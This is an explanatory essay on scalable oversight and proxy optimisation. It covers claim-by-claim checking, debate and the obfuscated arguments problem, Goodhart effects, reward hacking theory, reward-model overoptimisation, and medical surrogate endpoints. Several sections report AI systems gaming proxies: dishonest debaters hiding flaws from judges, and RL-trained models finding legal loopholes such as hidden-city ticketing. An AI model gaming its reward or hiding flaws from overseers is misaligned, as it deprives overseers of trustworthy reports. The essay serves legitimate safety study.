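Claim-by-claim checking can also cover what a text implies. ClaimDecomp, a 2022 dataset that Akhter and colleagues describe, breaks political claims into yes-or-no questions, some about what the claim states and others about what it implies. For the Northway answer, an implied question might be "Does Northway cancel fewer flights than other airlines?" But the dataset's questions were derived from the explanations of journalists who had already investigated each claim. An automatic checker for new texts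 would first have to work out which conclusion readers are likely to draw, then search for facts that undermine it.

Every text leaves something out, so the checker would also have to decide which omissions matter. The total cancellation rate matters to Ruth, who has a dinner to get to, but might not matter to a designer comparing aircraft seats. The same true sentences could therefore mislead one reader and still be useful to another, and the checker can't find out from a source such as Wikipedia which of them is asking.

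## Whether checked parts make a checked whole

All six claims in the chatbot's second answer to Ruth Adler were true, but together they misled her. Any method that checks a task in pieces, whether these are claims, criteria or subtasks, relies on the same argument:

1. Correctness: every part is right.
2. Coverage: the parts include everything the task requires.
3. Fit: the parts work together, so combining them adds no new errors.
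4. Therefore the whole is right.

A checker that examines the parts one at a time tests whether each is correct, but not whether they cover the whole task or fit together. *Post-Training on Office Work Improves Software Engineering* (2026) gives examples of what such a checker can miss when an agent reviews a company's software subscriptions. The agent fails on coverage when it converts every contract to a monthly cost, which makes prices easy to compare but hides that one annual contract renews next week, the deadline the review is about. It fails on fit when it cancels a cheap, barely used tool, which closes the budget gap but breaks a connection that another tool needs. Both subtasks would pass a check of whether the agent completed them. Training has the same gap, because a reward for solved subtasks doesn't depend on whether they were the right subtasks to create, as *Self-Evaluating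 Recursive Agents* (2026) points out.

It can also be hard to tell whether each part is correct, because some parts still need judgment. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) consider the task of deciding whether an advanced AI system is safe. One subtask is to decide how much an experiment on a different model reveals about the system in question, and experts may disagree. Splitting the task still helps if people can judge each part more reliably than the whole.

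### Fifty steps at 2 percent

Suppose a task has 50 necessary steps, and each has a 2 percent chance of containing an error that the checker misses. If the errors are independent, the chance that all 50 steps are right is 0.98⁵⁰, or about 36 percent. Raising that chance to 95 percent would require a missed-error rate of about one in a thousand per step.

The result changes a lot if the errors are related, even though each step keeps its 2 percent risk:

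| Source of the errors | Chance that all 50 steps are right |
|---|---|
| Each step fails independently | 36% |
| Half the risk is independent, half comes from one shared cause | 60% |
| One shared cause, such as a misread definition, spoils every step at once | 98% |
| Exactly one step is always wrong, and it could be any of them | 0% |

A shared cause of error helps here because every step is necessary, so 50 errors do no more harm than one. But it hurts when the parts are meant to back each other up. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that an AI system is safe, but all rely on the same theory of how such systems behave. Suppose each paper has a 20 percent chance of being wrong. If the errors were independent, all ten papers would be wrong about once in ten million cases. If every error comes from the shared theory, all ten are wrong 20 percent of the time.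 Even if each paper's uncertainty is reported accurately, treating the papers as independent would produce far too much confidence in the combined conclusion.

Later steps can also expose earlier errors. If they reveal nine out of ten in time for someone to fix them, the remaining risk per step is 0.2 percent and the chance that the whole is correct rises to 90 percent. Tao expected this to happen with the mistranslated lemma. But later steps expose an error only if it makes something fail visibly. *OrchestraBench* (2026) measured how far errors spread through chains of AI agents. For silent errors, such as a result with the wrong meaning, the average spread grew from 0.93 to 4.67 as the chains grew from three levels to seven. For tool faults it stayed at 0, presumably because a failing tool usually produces an error message.

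### Hard questions from small judgments

The research organisation Ought studied *factored cognition*, which means solving hard problems by combining small contributions from people who don't see the whole problem. Ought's *Factored Cognition* starts with the questions that someone can answer in 15 minutes at a computer, which is enough time to look up facts but not to learn an unfamiliar field of physics. Ought hoped that the person could answer much harder questions by passing subquestions to others, who could split them again.

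Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, turned a similar idea into a training method called *iterated amplification*:

1. A person splits a question into easier ones and gives them to copies of a weak model.
2. The person combines the copies' answers into an answer that the model could not have given alone.
3. Training teaches the model to give such answers directly.
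4. The person repeats the process with the improved model and harder questions.

Nobody has to judge a hard answer as a whole, but any error in the combined answers becomes part of the next model's training. Christiano and colleagues tested the method on algorithmic problems, which are much easier to split cleanly than questions about good advice.

### Experiments with split judgments

An early attempt on a more natural task was summarising whole novels. In *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021) trained a version of GPT-3 to summarise short sections, then summarise those summaries, and so on up to the whole book. The people who supervised it hadn't read the books. The summaries were sensible, but matched the quality of human-written ones for only about 5 percent of books. If the first summaries leave out a detail, it can't return later, and a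 person who sees only those summaries can't notice that it is missing.

Ought (2020) tested whether people could judge an argument in pieces. Experts read film reviews, wrote true or false claims about them, and supported each with subclaims and quotations. Other participants each judged one step without seeing the review, and a claim passed only if every step did. The method accepted 10 of 24 true claims and 1 of 25 false ones, but Ought chose the pass marks after seeing the data. With a different setting, the share of accepted claims that were true fell from about 90 to 60 percent.

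With that setting, nine false claims passed, and in eight of them the judges had overlooked missing evidence. One claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread abroad despite a ban in China. The subclaims covered the film's politics, its reception, and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading, but the reviewer was actually excited about the film's artistic take on history. Ought did test coverage and fit by asking participants to judge whether the subclaims supported the main claim, but that judgment was itself hard.

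More recent experiments show larger gains on material that splits cleanly into parts. In *Optimizing Query Decomposition for Reliable Validation*, Zhang, Roy and Yang (2026) tested a tool that cuts a long database query written by a language model into blocks, each with its own requirement in English. The reviewer rejects the query if any block fails. In a study with 20 students, reviewers caught 10 of 11 errors with the blocks and 4 of 11 when they read whole queries. They accepted every correct query either way. The difference in errors caught is large, but it comes from only two questions.

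The gain was smaller for a language model. GPT-5.6 Sol caught 25.1 percent of 243 wrong queries when it judged them whole and 39.9 percent with the blocks. When it judged each whole query as many times as there were blocks, and one rejection was enough to reject the query, it caught 34.2 percent. So more than half of the gain came from having more chances to reject a query. With even smaller blocks, three models caught 27 to 35 percentage points more of the errors than when they judged whole queries, but they accepted 29 to 35 points fewer of the correct queries.

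Splitting a question into subtasks can also leave out its main point. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5-mini divide questions into about nine subtasks each. People answered the subtasks the model was unsure about, and the model combined the answers. Accuracy rose by 25 points on questions about long texts and by 10 on factual searches, but it did not change on three tests of spotting deception. The subtasks in those tests covered the topic of the conversation, such as gardening advice, and none addressed whether the AI was behaving suspiciously. On difficult science questions, accuracy fell by 41.7 points, perhaps because the participants weren't experts. The study tested this method on only 191 questions, so the figures for each type of question are rough.

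Results for checking a text claim by claim are similarly mixed. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (2026) found that judging an answer as a whole was 7 to 16 points more accurate than judging it claim by claim on one set of questions, but less accurate on another.

### A flaw that nobody can find

If a task has too many parts for a human judge to check, the judge needs help finding the flawed ones. In *debate*, two AI systems defend opposing answers. They split the disputed claim into subclaims, choose one to argue about, and split that again, until the judge can settle what remains. The judge checks only one path through the argument and relies on the honest debater to steer it to a flaw.

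In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano report from tests with human debaters that a dishonest debater can often build an argument with a fatal error that neither side can locate. This is the *obfuscated arguments problem*. In an example from cryptography, the dishonest debater claims that a number is prime when it is the product of two huge primes. A quick test shows that the number isn't prime, but it doesn't reveal the factors, and no known method can find them in a reasonable time. The debater divides the possible values of the smaller factor into 50 ranges and claims that each range contains no factor. One of these claims is false, but neither side can find out which.

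Exactly one of these 50 claims is false. Both debaters know this, but neither knows which one. If the honest debater challenges a claim at random, there is a 98 percent chance that the claim is true and the dishonest debater wins. This case corresponds to the last row of the table above, where the whole is certainly wrong even though each step is very likely right.

Barnes and Christiano think a judge might see through this example, because factoring is known to be hard. But they could build similar arguments for all the physics questions they were studying. The judge sees a long argument, one debater who trusts it, and another who insists that it contains a flaw but can't point to it. A correct argument under attack from a dishonest opponent looks almost the same to the judge. They conclude that people can trust an argument only if it is small enough to search for a flaw, or robust enough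 to be wrong only when it has many flaws. They expect the problem to affect iterated amplification too.

### Estimating doubt instead of finding the flaw

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) changes the rules so that the honest side doesn't have to find the flaw. One system, the prover, splits its answer into subclaims, and the other, the estimator, gives each a probability. The prover then picks a subclaim and says whether its probability is too high or too low, and the debate continues with that subclaim. In the last round, a human judgment replaces the estimate. The prover's reward grows with the estimator's error, but only if the prover named the right direction.

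In the factoring example, the estimator can give each of the 50 claims a 98 percent chance of being true and say that exactly one is false, so the number isn't prime. Its estimate is only 2 points off on each of the 49 true claims, so the prover could earn much only by identifying the false one, which it can't do.

But a dishonest estimator can do the same to a correct argument. Suppose 50 subclaims are all true and all necessary. The estimator again gives each one a 98 percent probability and claims that exactly one is false. It is completely wrong about the conclusion but only 2 percentage points off on each subclaim, so an honest prover earns little by exposing it.

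Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the prover's argument to be *stable*. Suppose each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, however the errors are related. The argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε:

Pr[the conclusion changes] ≤ ρε

In the fragile argument, which has 50 necessary subclaims, an ε of 2 percent can change the conclusion with certainty, so ρ has to be 50. The claim that most studies find a drug effective is stable if two-thirds of them do. With 60 studies, 40 are favourable, and at least 10 of those would have to be wrong to remove the majority. That is an error rate of 25 percent among the favourable studies, so ρ is only 4. The number of debates needed for a useful training signal grows roughly as ρ to the power of the number of rounds. With three rounds, that is about 64 debates for the drug claim and 125,000 for the fragile argument.

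An honest estimator can still beat a wrong argument on average if the argument is unstable. Instability therefore leads to false rejects rather than false accepts, which is safer. But the result is a theorem about rewards, and it assumes that the human judgments in the last round are right. The computation the estimator needs also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims per round, so each round can have only a few. The July 2026 revision corrects an error in an earlier version's main theorem, which came from how that version defined stability. Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave training experiments with language models to later work. They suggest that proofs in Lean could handle mathematical claims, which often depend on every step.

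### Program modules joined by contracts

Formal verification handles long chains of necessary steps well. Suppose a programmer writes a Dafny method called Spread, which returns the difference between the largest and smallest numbers in a list. It calls the Max method from earlier and a similar one called Min. To verify Spread, Dafny uses only Max's contract, not the code inside it. Dafny has to prove that the list isn't empty before the call, as Max's precondition requires, and then prove from the postconditions of Max and Min that Spread returns the right difference.

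This procedure tests all the premises of the composition argument:

- Correctness: each method has its own proof.
- Coverage: if the contracts of Max and Min don't guarantee enough, the proof of Spread fails. This would happen if Max's contract gave only the upper bound.
- Fit: Dafny checks the precondition at every call.

Programmers can replace Max with a faster version without verifying Spread again, as long as the new version meets the same contract. The risk of a wrong proof is tiny and comes mostly from shared causes such as a bug in the verifier, so the chance that a program with 50 such methods is right doesn't fall to 36 percent. People still have to read the specification of the whole program, as they do with a final theorem.

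Zhang and colleagues prove a similar theorem for database queries. A query is correct if its blocks recombine into the original query, each block's inputs match what the earlier blocks are required to produce, the last block is required to answer the user's question, and every block meets its requirement. But the contracts that state these requirements are in English, and a person or model judges each block. In one query, a block kept rows that had no match in another table, and a later block turned each one into an extra line in the result. Each block looked right on its own, but a reader of the whole query could see the error. A formal contract would have had to specify what happens to unmatched rows.

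### Qualities that resist splitting

Contracts work when people can write down everything about one part that another part depends on. The coherence of an essay is hard to put in this form, because it depends on how the paragraphs relate to each other. An essay with 20 paragraphs has 190 pairs of paragraphs that might contradict each other, and some contradictions appear only when three or more are read together. The same problem can occur within a paragraph. One of Ought's film reviews described a decent woman's run of bad encounters. No single sentence revealed much about the film's quality, but the paragraph as a whole was clearly favourable.

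Security has a similar problem, made worse by an opponent who looks for gaps between the parts. Suppose Ruth's airline app shows the last four digits of a passenger's payment card to anyone with the booking code, and the airline's phone line resets the password of anyone who can state those digits. Each rule is defensible on its own, but together they let a stranger with a photo of Ruth's boarding pass take over her account. Designers can prevent some of these attacks with contracts that limit what each part may reveal, as seL4's proofs do, but an attacker can still use whatever the contracts leave out, such as timing.

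For such qualities, someone has to examine the whole as well as the parts. Zhang and colleagues found that when GPT-5.6 Sol read whole queries, it caught 13 errors that it had missed in the blocks. Rejecting any query that failed either check caught 110 of the 243 wrong queries, compared with 97 for the blocks alone, and added at most two false rejections.

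## Why a surrogate comes apart from its goal

A good surrogate can become a bad one because people rely on it. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart, writing about British monetary policy, observed that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. People now apply *Goodhart's law* to any measure that stops being useful when it becomes a target. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a *Goodhart effect* as what happens when optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. "Proxy" is the usual word for a surrogate in this literature.

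### Four kinds of Goodhart effect

Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish four kinds. All of them can affect any conversion, but each is easiest to see in a different technique.

*Regressional* effects come from noise, such as a judge model's random errors in applying a rubric. Manheim and Garrabrant write the score as M = G + noise, where G is the goal. Suppose true quality and the judge's errors are both normally distributed with equal variance. An answer that scores 4 points above average is then, on average, only 2 points better in true quality, and the judge's errors account for the other 2. Choosing the top-scoring answer still improves quality, but by less than the difference in scores. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of picking basketball players by height alone.

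Noise in a score does more damage when very large errors are fairly common. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) found only a weak effect when errors are normally distributed. But if very large errors are more common than very large differences in true quality, the score and the goal can become negatively correlated among the top scorers, so that picking the highest score is worse than picking a moderately high one.

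*Extremal* effects occur when optimisation leads to situations unlike those in which the surrogate matched the goal. For example, a wind gauge may be accurate until the wind exceeds its design limit. Learned simulators have this problem when a policy departs from the recorded behaviour, as the robot's did when the simulated box teleported into its grasp.

*Causal* effects occur when someone raises the score without affecting what made the score a good sign. Writers who know their subject make few false claims and tend to give a fair picture, so a high share of supported claims is normally a sign of a reliable text. But a model trained to raise that share can add trivial claims and drop risky ones without knowing any more about the subject.

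*Adversarial* effects involve another party with its own aims. In a possibly untrue story about colonial India, the British paid for dead cobras, so people bred cobras to kill. Among the four techniques, proof checking is the clearest case. Honest users of Lean were very unlikely to stumble on the kernel bug behind the Collatz "disproof", but Ramana Kumar was looking for one.

Averaging several judges reduces random noise if their errors are independent, but it wouldn't have stopped the teleporting box or the cobra breeders.

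### Two qualities and one score

Suppose Ruth Adler's airline scores its agent on how accurately it records bookings, but not on how well it explains them to customers. The agent divides 100 units of effort between the two. Each quality equals the square root of the effort spent on it, so extra effort helps less and less, and the goal is the sum of the two qualities. Training raises the score by moving effort from explanations to records:

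| Effort on records | Effort on explanations | Quality of records (the score) | Quality of explanations | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 96 | 2.0 | 9.8 | 11.8 |
| 36 | 64 | 6.0 | 8.0 | 14.0 |
| 50 | 50 | 7.1 | 7.1 | 14.1 |
| 64 | 36 | 8.0 | 6.0 | 14.0 |
| 96 | 4 | 9.8 | 2.0 | 11.8 |
| 100 | 0 | 10.0 | 0.0 | 10.0 |

The score rises throughout the table. The goal rises until effort is evenly split, then falls, and ends lower than it began. In the first row, moving one more unit of effort from the explanations to the records raises the quality of the records by about 0.25 and lowers that of the explanations by only about 0.05. The gain shrinks and the loss grows as more effort moves, and the goal starts to fall once the loss exceeds the gain.

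Where this happens depends on how much people value the unmeasured quality. If the goal counts explanations w times as much as records, the best amount of effort to spend on records is 100/(1 + w²) units, which is 20 if explanations count double and 80 if they count half. If explanations count double and the agent already spends 36 units on records, training makes the service worse from the first step.

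### Leaving things out

The airline example is a small version of a model in *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommendation system care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but include only the first two in its objective. As the system optimizes that objective, the total value of all four rises at first and then falls. The same happens if the objective includes any other two.

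Their general result concerns a person who values several attributes of the world and a robot whose objective mentions only some of them. It shows that the robot eventually makes the person worse off than any level one cares to name, under these assumptions:

- The person prefers more of every attribute, and the robot's objective rises with every attribute it mentions.
- Limited resources force trade-offs between the attributes.
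- Pushing the world far enough in any direction is either impossible or makes the person worse off.
- At least one unmentioned attribute can fall low enough to outweigh the gains.
- The robot keeps optimising until its objective is as high as it can get.

In the airline example, the quality of explanations can't fall below 0, which limits the damage. An agent that can also destroy customers' trust or leak their data can do much more harm.

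Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to have the robot leave every unmentioned attribute unchanged. Any gain on its objective is then a real gain, but it is hard to make a robot protect things that nobody has listed. The second is to revise the objective regularly so that it includes the attributes for which a little more effort currently does the most good. Small improvements on the objective are then guaranteed to help, provided the robot doesn't waste resources. The airline could safely reward records alone at the top of the table, but it would have to stop before the middle.

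### Paying for one task out of two

In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991) studied the same problem among employees. Critics of paying teachers by their students' test scores had argued that teachers would neglect curiosity, creative thinking and other skills that the tests miss. Holmstrom and Milgrom used a model to show when the critics are right.

In the simplest case, a worker spends t₁ hours on a task that the employer can measure and t₂ hours on one that it can't. The wage is a fixed sum plus a bonus α for each unit of measured output, and the burden on the worker depends only on the total hours, t₁ + t₂. Moving an hour to the measured task earns more for the same burden, so with any positive α the worker drops the unmeasured task completely, as in the last row of the airline's table. If the employer needs both tasks done, and the worker will do some work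 without a bonus, the best α is 0, which means paying a fixed wage even though the employer can measure one of the tasks well.

The harder a worker's other tasks are to measure, the weaker the incentive for any one task should be. Employers can also divide the work so that one person does the measurable tasks, with a strong bonus, and another does the rest for a fixed wage.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) note in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* that writing a reward function for AI is closely related to this problem. An airline could train one model hard on booking records, which a program can check, and use a different one to talk to customers. The analogy has limits because training can also increase how much an AI system gets done in total.

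### Surrogates that can't be hacked

A developer might hope to find a surrogate that is simpler than the goal but safe to optimise. Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, asked when this is possible. They call two reward functions *hackable* if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. Writing J₁ and J₂ for a policy's expected total reward under each, this means that there are policies π and π′ with

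J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′).

If no such pair exists, raising one reward can never lower the other.

Their example is a robot that can clean an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, all of which its owner values equally. A reward of 1 for the attic and 1 for the bedroom is unhackable, because any plan that scores higher than another cleans at least one more of those two rooms, which makes up for a missed kitchen. A reward for the attic alone is hackable, because it ranks cleaning only the attic above cleaning the other two rooms.

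But even the safe reward fails if the robot can act at random. Cleaning only the attic, half the time, scores 0.5 and is worth 0.5 to the owner, while always cleaning the kitchen scores 0 and is worth 1. Skalse and colleagues prove more generally that when all random policies are available, a surrogate is unhackable only if it ranks every policy exactly as the goal does, or if one of the two gives every policy the same score. Considering only policies that score well doesn't help. The proof assumes a finite number of situations and actions, and rewards that depend only on the current situation and action.

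If the robot can choose only from a finite list of policies, some unhackable surrogate that differs from the goal nearly always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a condition that the original theorem needed to exclude a degenerate case. However, a developer who can't write down the goal has no obvious way of recognising that surrogate. The 2026 paper also extends the negative result to simulators. Among all random policies, an imperfect simulator either ranks some pair in the wrong order or makes no meaningful comparison at all, and restricting the robot to a finite list no longer guarantees that a safe imperfect simulator exists. There is still a *safe horizon*, a task length below which wrong rankings stay within a chosen tolerance.

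In these theorems, a pair of reward functions counts as hackable even if training would never find the policies on which they disagree, so Skalse and colleagues stress that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan wanted a definition that captures realistic cases, which they gave in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, a surrogate that correlates with the goal under some reference behaviour is hackable if fully optimising it gives a worse result than the reference. The airline's score is also hackable in this sense, since the goal falls from 11.8 to 10.

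### How much optimisation a surrogate can bear

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured the rise and fall in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), which appeared at a conference in 2023. They used a large model as a stand-in for human preferences, so that they could compute the "true" reward, and trained smaller reward models on its choices. They then optimised a language model against a smaller model and tracked the true reward. A common measure of how far the optimised model has moved from its starting behaviour is the KL divergence, K. With d = √K, the curve for reinforcement learning has the form

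R(d) = d(α − β log d),

where α and β depend on the size of the reward model and the amount of data. It peaks at d = e^(α/β − 1) and then falls. Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, found that the same formula fits methods that train on preferences without a separate reward model.

The older work found no clean rule for how the peak depends on the amount of preference data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, supply one. If M is the number of comparisons between answers that the reward model learned from, the achievable true gain grows roughly as

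√min(log M, K).

When K is smaller than log M, there is too little optimisation to use all of the available gain. Once K exceeds log M, the data limit the gain, and further optimisation risks fitting the reward model's errors. Aouad and colleagues therefore advise raising K in step with log M.

They tested the formula with a 70-billion-parameter model as the true reward, and with reward models of up to 4 billion parameters trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. It explained 95 to 99 percent of the variation in the peak gain, while a straight line in M, the number of comparisons, explained 48 to 57 percent. For the smallest reward model, though, log M fitted about as well as the formula. The square root of a logarithm grows so slowly that, by this formula, going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises the limit by only about 40 percent.

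The theory assumes that answer quality follows a normal distribution, and the experiments selected or reweighted existing answers instead of training a model. In their 2022 study, Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the reward model deliberately, and expected that the curves might not hold for models that can.

### Drift with nobody optimising

A surrogate can also go wrong when the system doesn't change. Suppose the airline's agent spends 36 units of effort on records, scores 6 and is never trained again. Then the airline introduces complicated new fares, and customers now value explanations twice as much as records. The agent still scores 6, but the best amount of effort to spend on records has fallen from 50 units to 20. The agent used to spend slightly too much effort on explanations and now spends too little.

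Each technique can go out of date. The formula for basic economy fares became wrong when the airline changed the rule. A simulator built from last year's customers becomes outdated if many passengers start to book through AI assistants, which write very differently from people. A medical rubric may still award points for advice that doctors have since abandoned. A claim checker that looks up baggage fees on an old web page will reject the correct new fee and accept the old one.

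Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second remedy helps to explain these cases. Their guarantee holds only near the state of the world for which someone chose the objective. In their model the robot moves the world away from that state, but the guarantee also fails if changes in fares, customers or medicine move it. This drift is easy to miss because the score doesn't change, whereas an unusually fast rise in the score may make someone suspicious when a system exploits its surrogate.

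### Loopholes in 72 rule systems

Laws and contracts are surrogates too, because their thresholds and exceptions stand in for a purpose. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, tested whether reinforcement learning would lead a model to loopholes in them. They built 72 simulated rule systems. Of these, 32 came from real regulations whose loopholes had since been closed, with the corrections removed. The other 40 contained planted loopholes, half of them in invented worlds. Training worked like this:

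1. The model reads the rules and how outcomes are scored, and proposes a plan. Nobody asks it to find loopholes.
2. A second model, acting as the simulator, translates the plan into actions and computes the outcome.
3. Plans with better outcomes earn more reward.
4. Whenever a plan exploits a loophole, the system adds a rule against it, and the model has to find something else.

In one system, a traveller earns one point for every dollar saved on air fare and 50 points for arriving. The trained model recommended "hidden city" tickets. For example, a traveller going from Boston to Denver could buy a cheaper ticket to Salt Lake City with a stop in Denver, and leave the airport there. The model's plan included taking only hand luggage, since checked bags would go on to Salt Lake City, and not linking a frequent flyer account to the booking. Earlier corrections had closed ten loopholes. With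 those corrections removed, the model's plans matched nine of the ten.

Across the 32 real cases, the trained model found 61 percent of the known loopholes, while the same model without training found 54 percent in as many attempts. The model may well have already read about some of these loopholes. Training also didn't beat the best alternative on the planted loopholes. The stronger evidence for training is that its effect carried over from the real cases, since the best model trained on them beat models trained directly on the planted loopholes by more than 15 points.

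Loopholes kept accumulating despite new rules in five systems that Liu and colleagues ran for ten times as long, and many later plans used the old mechanism in wording that fit the new rule. Making penalties 20 times larger mostly delayed the first discovery of a loophole. When the model reviewed its own plans, it flagged only 37 percent of the loopholes. Liu and colleagues present these results as evidence of a mechanism, not as a measure of real economic damage, because models simulated the institutions and judged the matches.

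### Famous problems and understanding

On September 11, 2026, 25 Fields medallists published a declaration against AI companies' use of mathematical problems as a benchmark. A week earlier, AI had solved one of the field's biggest open problems (Howlett, *25 winners of math's 'Nobel Prize' decry the AI invasion of their discipline*). The medallists don't dispute such successes, but they say solving problems is "only a tool and proxy" for conceptual understanding and insight (quoted in KIberblick, *25 Fields-Medaillen gegen das Benchmark-Rennen*, 2026).

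Liu Jia's Chinese news report *陶哲轩、邓煜等25位菲尔兹奖得主联合发警告！* (2026) gives the medallists' reasons in more detail. Famous problems served as landmarks because whoever solved one had usually found a new idea. Other mathematicians then discussed and simplified the idea until students could learn it, which could take decades. The medallists fear that companies announce AI solutions too fast to allow for this process or to credit earlier work properly. They also point out that teachers set problems to develop the abilities research requires, which students don't develop by getting an instant answer.

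A solved problem used to be good evidence of understanding because people could hardly solve one without it. An AI system can produce the solution directly, so a solution is no longer good evidence of understanding, even if every proof is correct. In Manheim and Garrabrant's terms, this is a causal effect.

Timothy Nguyen, a mathematician at Google DeepMind, agrees that the value of mathematics lies in understanding but expects the objections to look weaker over time. In Proofs and Prompts' *Two responses to “A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics”* (2026), he argues that what counts as understanding has always changed. The classification of finite simple groups already fills thousands of pages, more than any one mathematician can fully absorb. He argues that groups of mathematicians could interpret an AI system's proofs in the same way.

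The shortened proof of the Riemann hypothesis partly supports both sides. It is much easier to study than the original, but someone still has to study it, and a benchmark that counts solved problems gives companies no reason to pay anyone to do so.

### Large gains from imperfect surrogates

Optimising an imperfect surrogate can still be worthwhile. The measured curves rise before they fall, so a developer who stops near the peak keeps the gain. Skalse and colleagues wrote in 2022 that, with some care, developers had usually been able to avoid reward hacking in practice.

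Real work gives similar evidence. METR's maintainers rejected many AI-written patches that had passed the tests, but the ones they accepted solved problems in real projects. In the Center for AI Safety's test of paid freelance work, AI systems now match professionals about six times as often as when the test came out. Developers train models on many things besides checkable scores, so these gains can't be credited to surrogates alone, but they do show that years of optimising against imperfect measures haven't stopped models from getting better at useful work.

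The airline example shows how this is possible. It fixed the total effort at 100, but training can also make an agent more capable. If the agent comes to have the equivalent of 400 units and spends all of them on records, the quality of the records is 20 and the quality of the explanations is 0. The goal is then 20, which is below the 28.3 that an even split would give but well above the 11.8 it started from, so the airline is much better off even though the agent completely neglects explanations.

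But this holds only if the two qualities are added together. If the goal is instead their product, because a booking is useless to a customer who doesn't understand it, the same agent is worth 20 × 0 = 0, however capable it becomes. Much of the disagreement about imperfect surrogates is about which case applies. Ruth might accept a curt agent that found her cheaper flights, but no discount would make up for landing in Denver without a wheelchair.

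## Testing a surrogate against its goal

A developer who stops training near the peak keeps most of the gain. Finding the peak requires comparing the surrogate with the goal, because the surrogate's score alone doesn't show where the peak is. Medical researchers have had this problem for decades, since the outcome that matters, such as survival, can take years to observe. They often measure a *surrogate endpoint* instead, such as blood pressure or tumour size, which gives an answer sooner and with fewer patients.

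### Extra heartbeats and deaths

People who have extra heartbeats after a heart attack are more likely to die suddenly. Several drugs suppress the extra beats, but as the *Preliminary report* (1989) of the Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial (CAST) explains, nobody knew whether they also prevented deaths. CAST's doctors looked for patients whose extra beats a drug could suppress, then randomly assigned each patient to the drug or a placebo. The drugs worked in these patients as judged by the surrogate, the suppression of extra beats.

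According to the medical digest Journal Watch, 63 of the 755 patients on two of the drugs, encainide and flecainide, had died after an average of 10 months (8.3 percent), compared with 26 of the 743 on placebo (3.5 percent). The investigators stopped both drugs early. *The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial* (1990) points out that earlier records on more than 3,000 patients had shown no sign of the danger. Those records had no placebo group, so deaths caused by the drugs probably looked like deaths from heart disease.

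A few months before CAST's first results, Prentice (1989), in *Surrogate Endpoints in Clinical Trials*, had proposed a strict standard. A test for a difference between treatments on the surrogate must also be a valid test for a difference on the true endpoint. *Carotid intimal-media thickness as a surrogate for cardiovascular disease events* breaks this down into four criteria for a treatment Z, a surrogate S and a true endpoint T:

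1. Z affects T.
2. Z affects S.
3. T depends on S.
4. Once S is known, Z gives no further information about T: Pr(T | S, Z) = Pr(T | S).

In CAST, the drugs suppressed the extra heartbeats, and the extra beats predicted death, so the surrogate met criteria 2 and 3. Criterion 3 requires only a correlation, but criterion 4 requires the treatment's whole effect on the true endpoint to occur through the surrogate. The surrogate failed criterion 4 because patients on the drugs died far more often than their extra-beat counts would have suggested. Encainide and flecainide also affected survival in some way that those counts did not measure.

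Whether a surrogate is valid therefore depends on the treatment. Prentice's example is smoking, which might serve as a surrogate for lung cancer when comparing anti-smoking programmes but not when comparing drugs meant to prevent the cancer. Prentice was "somewhat pessimistic" about finding many surrogates that qualify, and *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease* calls the main requirement probably unrealistic. Regulators still use surrogates, but *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (2026) notes that many drugs given accelerated US approval based on a surrogate do not reach full approval after trials with clinical endpoints.

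### Training as the treatment

In AI training, the treatment is the training run, the surrogate is the score, and the true endpoint is how well the output meets the goal. Developers usually check criterion 3, whether higher-scoring outputs are better. To check criterion 4, they would have to test whether outputs with the same score are equally good before and after training.

Ruth Adler's airline could take 100 conversations from before training and 100 from after, all with a rubric score of 8, and have experts grade them without knowing which were which. Suppose the experts accept 90 of the old conversations and 70 of the new ones. A score of 8 is then a weaker sign that experts will accept a conversation, because training has changed something that matters to customers and that the rubric doesn't measure. The panel of stronger judges found an extreme case when it preferred an untrained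 model's medical answers despite their lower rubric scores. Passing the test would support the rubric only for this training run, since a longer run is a different treatment and would need its own test.

Companies often also want to know whether a product change that raises the product's score will make customers better off. Schultzberg (2026), in *When Can You Ship on Evals Alone?*, calls this property trial-level surrogacy and proves that neither it nor Prentice's condition implies the other. For instance, the link between score and outcome might differ from one change to the next. To learn whether a score predicts the effects of changes, a company needs a record of many past changes and their effects on both the score and the real outcome.

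Schultzberg tried this on 183 headline experiments from the news site Upworthy. A judge model rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, and the real outcome was how many people clicked. After a correction for measurement noise, a headline's effect on the rating explained about 2 percent of the variation in its effect on clicks. The rule for approving a change without a live test would have required a gain of 134 points on a 100-point scale, so every change needed a live test. Schultzberg acknowledges that clarity and clicks are different things. The rating was already precise, and more precision wouldn't have helped.

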